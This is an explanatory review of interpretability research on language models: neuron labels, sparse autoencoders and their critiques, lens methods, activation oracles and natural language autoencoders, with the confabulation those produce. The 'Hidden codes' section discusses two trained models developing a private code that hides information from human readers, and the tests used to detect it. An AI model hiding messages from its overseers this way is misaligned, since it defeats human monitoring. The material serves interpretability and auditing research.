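GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to inspect one at a time. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short label for each one, as described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each word and proposed a label. Then, given only the label and some new text, it predicted the activation on each word. Each label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

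Here is an invented neuron whose activations on the six words of "She drove to Paris in June" are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2:

| Proposed label | Predicted activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| names of cities | 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.97 |
| capitalised words | 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0.57 |
| verbs of movement | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 |

This is a strict form of the readability test, because a label has to be accurate enough to predict how strongly the neuron or feature responds to new text.

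Only about a third of one percent of neurons, just over 1,000, had a label that scored at least 0.8. The project's technical paper also reports that 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a label that scored above 0.7, which means the label accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity. That count came from a mixture of random passages and passages that excite the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, 732 neurons had a label that scored above 0.7.

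The low scores had several possible causes. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels. Scores also fell as the model being explained got larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. OpenAI added that a neuron might stand for something people have no word for.

Changing the network was another option. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment with a different nonlinear function, which let a person quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of neurons, up from 35%. But the new function may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

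### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, one can leave its neurons alone and look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to do this. It takes a hidden state h and computes

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, each dᵢ is that feature's direction, with length 1, and n is usually much larger than the length of h. W, b, c and the directions are learned. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

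loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures how far the sum of features is from the hidden state. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them at a time, and λ sets how large the penalty is.

The triangle shows why the second term is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so d₁ alone reproduces the hidden state (1, 0) perfectly, and so does (1 + t)d₁ + td₂ + td₃ for any positive t. The second term is λ(1 + 3t), which is lowest at t = 0, when only feature 1 is active. This term also distorts the result slightly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when feature 1 has strength 0.95 instead of 1, because the lower strength reduces the second term by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

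Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and one of their autoencoders had 4,096 features. A person rated how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Some features responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences.

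In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues scaled this method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. In their report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, they state that the approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis and on superposition. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge. Its response to the photographs is good evidence for the label, because the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

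The researchers then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while Claude wrote its answers. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects the output in a way that matches its label. But such a strong edit cannot show what the feature does at normal values.

The list of features was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. In the same year, OpenAI tested how much information an autoencoder with 16 million features lost. It replaced GPT-4's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

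### Objections to the features

If an autoencoder finds the features a network uses, two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common.

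The features also depend on how many the autoencoder can learn. In a small autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, for letters, digits, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it leaves open which level of detail, if either, matches the network's own representation.

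Feature absorption is a bigger problem for the labels. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024, using features for a word's first letter. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on certain words that start with S, because another feature, specific to one word, represented the first letter instead.

This follows from the loss function. Suppose the hidden state for "short" contains two directions at right angles, one for the initial S and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. Using a separate feature for each adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reproduces the same state with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", though it still fires on "snake" and "seven". Anyone who labelled it from its strongest examples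 would be wrong about "short" with no sign of the mistake. An auditor relying on a deception feature could have the same problem.

Probing researchers had long used untrained networks as a control. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so part of what makes the features readable must come from the text. One proposed reason is that the text already has a sparse, overlapping structure, which a random network largely preserves.

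In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features are useful in practice by comparing classifiers built on them with ordinary classifiers on 113 data sets. They chose hard conditions in which the features might help, such as few examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The feature-based classifiers sometimes did better on individual data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

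A group at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. It tested probes on harmful requests, including some disguised in ways not found in the training examples. A plain linear probe detected both kinds almost perfectly. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features fitted the training examples but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The group then moved much of its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

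*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* objects to many researchers' hope that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model. The list would be complete only if every part of the model's computation consisted of such features, which no experiment has established.

### What defenders answer

Kenny Peng and colleagues made the best case for sparse autoencoders in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Kantamneni and DeepMind both tested concepts that people had named in advance, where a probe should win. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months in groups of autoencoder features, without having to specify calendar concepts in advance.

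It seems possible to reduce absorption. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders in which the first few features must reproduce the hidden state by themselves, then a longer list must, and so on. This forces the early features to stay general. Absorption fell considerably, though reconstruction became somewhat less accurate.

The reply on random networks is that an average score hides how they differ from trained ones. Features from trained models include abstract ones that clearly come from learned computation, but when a score rewards any feature that is easy to describe, a feature for a single word can score as high as a feature for a legal argument. If this reply is right, the features still have support, but the usual scores are poor evidence for them.

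I know of no comparable answer to the result on random seeds. Based on that result, Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way to divide up the space rather than as the list of features the model uses.

### Already clean?

By 2026, neurons had begun to look more useful for interpreting models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that accounting for a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement.

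In October Cammarata, now at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition, a case he had helped to make. The neuron that fires for cats and cars detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both have. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape label fits these new cases. Cammarata also re-examined the car signal that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. He reports that no later neuron reads that combination back out, so there is no sign that the network was storing the car there.

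In his best experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and the same data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, the neurons in smaller networks represented coarser categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This is a serious problem for superposition as an account of InceptionV1, though he himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

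For the remaining mixtures he proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and adds others, each close to what it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes another example from the essay, a neuron in a frontier model that fired on "pr", on strings of base64 and on some Bengali. The base64 strings contained "pr" words when decoded, and the Bengali did when translated.

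The explanation of the "pr" neuron is persuasive because it could have failed when he decoded the strings. The "iy" neuron is a weaker case. Each step of the chain makes sense, but somebody who labelled the neuron "iy" would be wrong about "do it yourself", and chains of small steps can connect almost any two things. Testing recursive generalization would require saying beforehand which mixtures it rules out.

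### From 1.7% to 90%

The numbers that drew attention came from language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls these audits preliminary. In GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times article reports, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough. The difficulty is in what was counted:

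| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | neuron | neuron | pole of a neuron |
| To pass | label predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | one main meaning | one main job |
| Share passing | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

A pole is one of the two signs a neuron's value can take. Neurons in models like Qwen compute

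a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where g and u are learned weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Because u·h can be negative, so can a. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles, though it would count as one polysemantic neuron.

The standard for passing changed even more. Suppose ten words give a neuron the values 10, 6, 0, 5, 0, 6, 0, 5, 0 and 0, where the 10 is for "Titanic" and the 5s and 6s are for other ships and voyages. The label "the Titanic" predicts 10 for that word and 0 for the rest. It scores 0.66, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 0.7. Someone who looks at the strongest response sees one main function with a few related ones, and passes the neuron. Cammarata notes in a footnote that the share depends on how much one counts weak activations and on what one regards as one thing, and he advises against taking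 any single number too seriously. His labelling tools in 2026 were also far better than GPT-4 was in 2023.

So the rise from 1.7% is partly real and partly due to a change of definition, and separating the two effects would require applying both tests to the same neurons. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is important, also says the figures aren't directly comparable.

### The replies

Neel Nanda, who found the mine-or-yours code in Othello-GPT and leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

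He also worries that labels for single neurons would be incomplete. In the Hindustan Times article's example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and the two neurons' labels would not reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and larger combinations are also possible.

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises two more replies from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

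Potts is too harsh on the InceptionV1 work, which includes an experiment others can repeat. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because they measure different things. A label describes when a neuron fires, but not how earlier neurons made it fire or what later ones do with the result.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, so results from other laboratories matter more than usual. IBTimes UK reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research.

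### Tests since the essay

Goodfire's own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of the same family. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each passage of text, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A label that covers only the strong activations may therefore leave out little that affects the model's predictions.

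They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions on new text. Given only a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they switched a neuron off and put back values that a model had simulated from the description. The simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could at best repair. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

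The comparison with random text is the easiest of these tests. If the neuron responds to Colorado, random text will hardly ever mention the state or anything like it, so a description that confused Colorado with Utah would still do well. The 73% is better evidence because it depends on the values and their effect. Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the essay's. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue that a neuron's important activations fall into a small number of groups that a person can describe.

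Most labels describe what makes a neuron fire, but a neuron affects the model only through what it adds to the hidden state, which is always its value a multiplied by one fixed vector w. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied what neurons add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

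This supports Cammarata's view from outside his company, although the measure is again new. A neuron could add one concept at a time and still add different concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons mostly stand for things related to the fact.

Understanding a behaviour requires studying groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) presents an automatic method for finding them. The method records which neurons matter for each prompt, links neurons that repeatedly matter together, and divides the resulting network into communities. A community is necessary if switching it off substantially changes the model's predictions. It is sufficient if the predictions stay largely the same when the other neurons in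 the same layers are switched off.

In one example, six neurons, together with four that are always active, could replace all the neurons in six layers. The median KL divergence between the predictions with and without this replacement was 0.053, where zero means they are identical. If it was computed with natural logarithms, that is roughly the difference between giving a word a probability of 80% and 65%. The communities cover a substantial fraction of prompts, so they partly capture the circuits that labels for single neurons leave out.

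Researchers have also given neurons the test that sparse autoencoders did badly on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

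## Translating hidden states into words

A neuron's label summarises its behaviour over many passages, but a hidden state is the joint result of thousands of neurons processing one passage. Several methods translate a single hidden state directly into words without using neuron labels. The simplest use only the language model's existing parts, while later ones train a second model to write a description. Training makes the text richer and more fluent, but also makes it easier for the second model to add details that the hidden state doesn't contain.

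### Reading through the output vocabulary

A language model has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, it takes the dot product of the final hidden state with every output vector, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This often gives sensible words because each layer adds its result to the state it receives, so the state changes gradually. The method works well in the later layers and badly in the early ones, where a direction may not yet represent what it does in the final layer.

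The tuned lens uses a linear map for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that when a model computes an intermediate result on the way to an answer, the tuned lens often shows the answer instead of the intermediate result.

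Their own method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a middle layer affects the last one. It uses the average

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the hidden state at one layer and position, and h_final is the last layer's state at that position or a later one. The derivative is a square table that records how much each number in h_final changes when one number in h changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts. In any one prompt, the derivative also reflects what the model happens to be doing there, and averaging leaves mostly the general tendency. The readout is then

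softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W holds the output vectors and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Without J, this is the logit lens.

In an invented example, each state has two numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "rabbit" and (0, 1) for "carrot". A middle layer has the state (0, 2), so the logit lens gives "carrot" a score of 2 and "rabbit" a score of 0. If the later layers, on average, rotate their input a quarter turn clockwise, J maps (0, 2) to (2, 0), and the Jacobian lens shows "rabbit".

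### Unwritten words and the workspace claim

The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top words included "arithmetic" and "math" at the lower layers, then "nine" and then "seven" at higher layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of "crookedly".

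They also tested whether the model uses these directions. When they asked it to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped the strengths of the state along the soccer and rugby directions, without changing anything else, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

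The researchers also compared the lens directions with the rest of the state. For each concept, they took the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder at equal strength.

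From results like these, Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run at the same time, and a small selection of their results becomes available to all of them, and so to speech and deliberate reasoning. The best evidence for the comparison is an edit that affects some tasks and spares others. The model reads a Spanish passage, and the researchers swap the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then names the language as French and gives "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it continues the passage in Spanish. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe this as one of the most striking results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

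Anthropic, which employs the researchers, invited that commentary. In it, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but point out that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of the brain's workspace. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same commentary, note that the theory assumes separate modules for the workspace to connect, and that the paper gives no evidence of them. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

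The lens finds only concepts that have a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and a few lens directions never account for more than 10% of a hidden state's variance. It can also miss concepts that are present. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) studied models that produce both text and images, using questions that refer to an object without naming it, such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" They fed the hidden state at "animal" into the model's own image generator, which drew the object for at least two-thirds of the questions in each of five models. At the same layer, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses put the object among their top ten words for at most four questions per model. The researchers had chosen that layer because it suited the image generator, so the comparison favours pictures,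 but the word lists clearly missed information in the hidden state.

### Asking questions about a state

Patchscopes (Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Haozhe Chen and colleagues, 2024) have the model describe its own hidden states in writing. Both methods save a hidden state from some text and give the model a new prompt that asks it to describe a placeholder word. At the placeholder, they replace the model's own hidden state with the saved one, and the model then writes its answer. Neither method requires training. However, Braun and colleagues mention that the model may follow its own expectations instead of the inserted state.

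Trained methods do much better on one shared test. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, took the hidden state at the end of passages of up to 64 tokens. Each method had to answer one question about the gist of the passage and one about a detail, and another language model marked the answers from 0 to 1:

| Method | Trained to read states | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral Small 24B |
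|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | no | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | no | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | yes | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | yes | 0.475 | 0.516 |

LatentQA, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about hidden states. To get training states with known contents, the researchers add an instruction to a conversation, for example to bring up quantum mechanics, and take the hidden states from it. Because they know the instruction, they know the right answers to questions about it. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who named such models activation oracles, added other training tasks, such as predicting the text around a state.

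A question can also prompt a false answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave a confident account of users choosing a memorable brand name. If a researcher asks an oracle whether a hidden state represents the user as Russian, a yes may be only a plausible guess. The method also relies on researchers thinking of what to ask.

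### A round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, designed the natural language autoencoder to work without questions or labels. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a paragraph of ordinary text takes the place of the list of features. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with the hidden state h. It then writes a description z.
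- The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map.

Training makes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible, with every h scaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is R² applied to whole vectors:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

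If the average squared distance is 0.50 between the hidden states and their mean, and 0.15 between the reconstructions and the true states, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

Two untrained copies can't start this process, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer state in place of a word and outputs nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start using summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the summary. After this warm start alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance.

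In the main training, the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same state, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor also learns from these descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its warm start. By the end of training, the fraction of variance explained reached 0.6–0.8.

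The descriptions also became more informative for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. The researchers measured this with five tests that have known answers. One checked whether a description reveals something about the user that the conversation implies. On a classification test with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, so most of the accuracy on that test came from the warm start.

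The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

### From rabbit to mouse

An earlier Anthropic study found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with Opus 4.6, using the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model normally follows with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break, before the model writes the second line, mentions a rabbit several times.

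To find out whether the model uses this plan, they edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ, gives the direction for steering:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), with length 5. If the original description gives (2.8, 3.6) and the edited one gives (2.2, 4.4), then Δ is (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With α = 0.5, the edit adds (−1.5, 2), a vector half as long as h in the direction of Δ, so h′ is (1.5, 6). Adding a multiple of Δ to h preserves whatever the description failed to capture about h.

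The researchers applied the edit only at the line break. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time. Other completions were odd, such as a line about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

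The edit was half as long as the hidden state, so it may have been strong enough to force the output. The new text also contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers and asked it for an odd one, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the formula and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The edit included neither "odd" nor any number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

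### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that allows good reconstruction but tells a human reader nothing. For instance, mentioning a jacket in the second paragraph might come to mean that the next word is a verb. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by changing their wording but not their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. These changes would have disrupted a code based on particular words or their order.

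Cutting each description to two or three sentences also made reconstruction considerably worse, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Both changes remove information, so the worse results are not evidence of a code. But the second result means that the reconstructor uses statements that contradict each other. The researchers expect that much longer training would eventually produce codes.

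### False claims

One description of the couplet refers to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this as its example of confabulation.

To see which claims go wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of ordinary text into separate claims and check each against the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, and claims about exact details did worse. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the theme as the Joseon dynasty but also named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On average,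 deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

The training objective helps to explain the pattern. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on 9 March 2002 with Carl Reiner as host. "An event was held" is a true description of its hidden state, while "a film awards ceremony in 2003", with the wrong host, is mostly false. If the true description gives a vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the original state and the false one gives 0.8, their squared errors are 0.8 and 0.4, since the squared error for vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine. Training will favour the false description because it brings the reconstructor closer to the right region. The wrong year adds little error if states for 2002 and 2003 are nearly the same.

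*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. For a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, all wrong, although the last two surnames look like distorted copies of the right one. The measure may be somewhat harsh because it checks claims only against the preceding text, so a correct claim about what the model was going to write next might count as unsupported.

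Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders for three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. According to Lek and colleagues, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner reported in 2026 that autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction scores but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility. A high score can therefore fit more than one account of the same state.

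### Whose knowledge is it?

Even a correct description may include information that was not in the hidden state, because the verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. If a hidden state contained only "Directors Guild awards, 2002", the verbalizer might know who hosted them and add the correct name. Millicent Li and colleagues (2026) and Bauer and colleagues (2026) made this possibility central to a dispute about verbalizers. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) still describe the dispute as open in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*.

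With natural language autoencoders, it is hard to rule out that the verbalizer supplies facts itself, because it starts as a copy of the model under study and has nearly the same knowledge. An accurate explanation therefore doesn't show which of the two supplied a fact. Even in the rabbit example, a verbalizer that detects a carrot and a line ending in "grab it" could work out the rhyme by itself. The edit shows that a direction made from the word "mouse" affects the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the original state already contained "rabbit". The earlier study of Haiku 3.5, which used other methods, is stronger evidence for that.

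Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the state contains, and that one can't tell which part of the state led to a given claim. They suggest that it has less room to do this than a model answering a follow-up question, because it sees one hidden state instead of the whole text. The warm start is another source of outside influence. The researchers asked Opus 4.5 to write the summaries by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about", which they say introduces unknown biases.

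### Remedies

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the confabulation to what the reconstruction score can't detect. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly narrows it to the first two. The average of those two is (0, 0), so any single guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2. The expected error is also 2 without the description, so the description doesn't improve the score even though it halves the possibilities.

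Their method, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstructor's task. It receives the true state with random noise added, along with the description, and must remove the noise. If the noisy state is (0.6, 0.6), it is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the description now settles the matter. The verbalizer's reward adds up the denoising errors over many levels of noise, so it depends on how far the description narrows down the possible states, and no longer on one best guess. In each column of results below, the first figure is for standard training and the second for Flow-NLA:

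| Model | Claims without support in the text | True continuation picked from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 97.6% → 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 96.2% → 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 96.0% → 95.4% |

For the last column, a language model read only the description and chose the passage's real continuation from ten candidates. Flow-NLA kept nearly all of the information this test measures and made fewer false claims, but most of its claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't require the claims to be true either, and Lek and colleagues say it may still favour unsupported wording.

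Zhao and colleagues do reward agreement with the source. Their system, AVPO, is trained to rebuild the original passage from the hidden state, much as inverters do with sentence embeddings, and is rewarded for preserving the gist, details, names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. On the shared test, AVPO scored 0.608 for Llama and 0.587 for Mistral when each model decoded its own states, well above the oracles. A reader can inspect the rebuilt text to see whether an error arose there or in the answer. But 28% of the texts for Llama and 56% of those for Mistral consisted largely of repeated phrases. Training a system to reproduce the input also doesn't reward it for reporting a plan that the input doesn't contain.

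De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write example texts that produce a hidden state close to a given direction, rather than make claims about that direction. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it and computing the cosine between the resulting hidden state and the direction. To compare methods, they had a language model identify the concepts behind 334 steering vectors, choosing from ten candidates each time. The language model was right 95.8% of the time with the generated examples, 92.8% with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, 85.3% with the Jacobian lens, and 61.4% with the best matches from a search through 10 million tokens of web text.

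Readers must still work out what the examples have in common, and the examples also convey themes better than details. The researchers planted triggers that made a model write certain words, then generated texts from the direction that detected each trigger. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code.

### How far fluent text counts as reading

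Descriptions from natural language autoencoders pass a generous version of the readability test but fail a strict one. With the autoencoders Anthropic released, a judge who saw only the description picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time, so the descriptions contain a good deal of correct information. But a reader who believed every sentence would be wrong more often than right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and repeated claims in the descriptions and treat these as hypotheses to confirm by other methods. Anthropic has used the descriptions this way in its safety audits of Claude models.

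The measured error rates apply only to claims about the input text. Readers can check these claims but don't need them, because they already have the text. The useful claims are about things the text leaves out, such as a planned rhyme or an unstated suspicion, and nobody knows whether these are wrong more or less often. An edit can test some of them, but each claim needs its own experiment.

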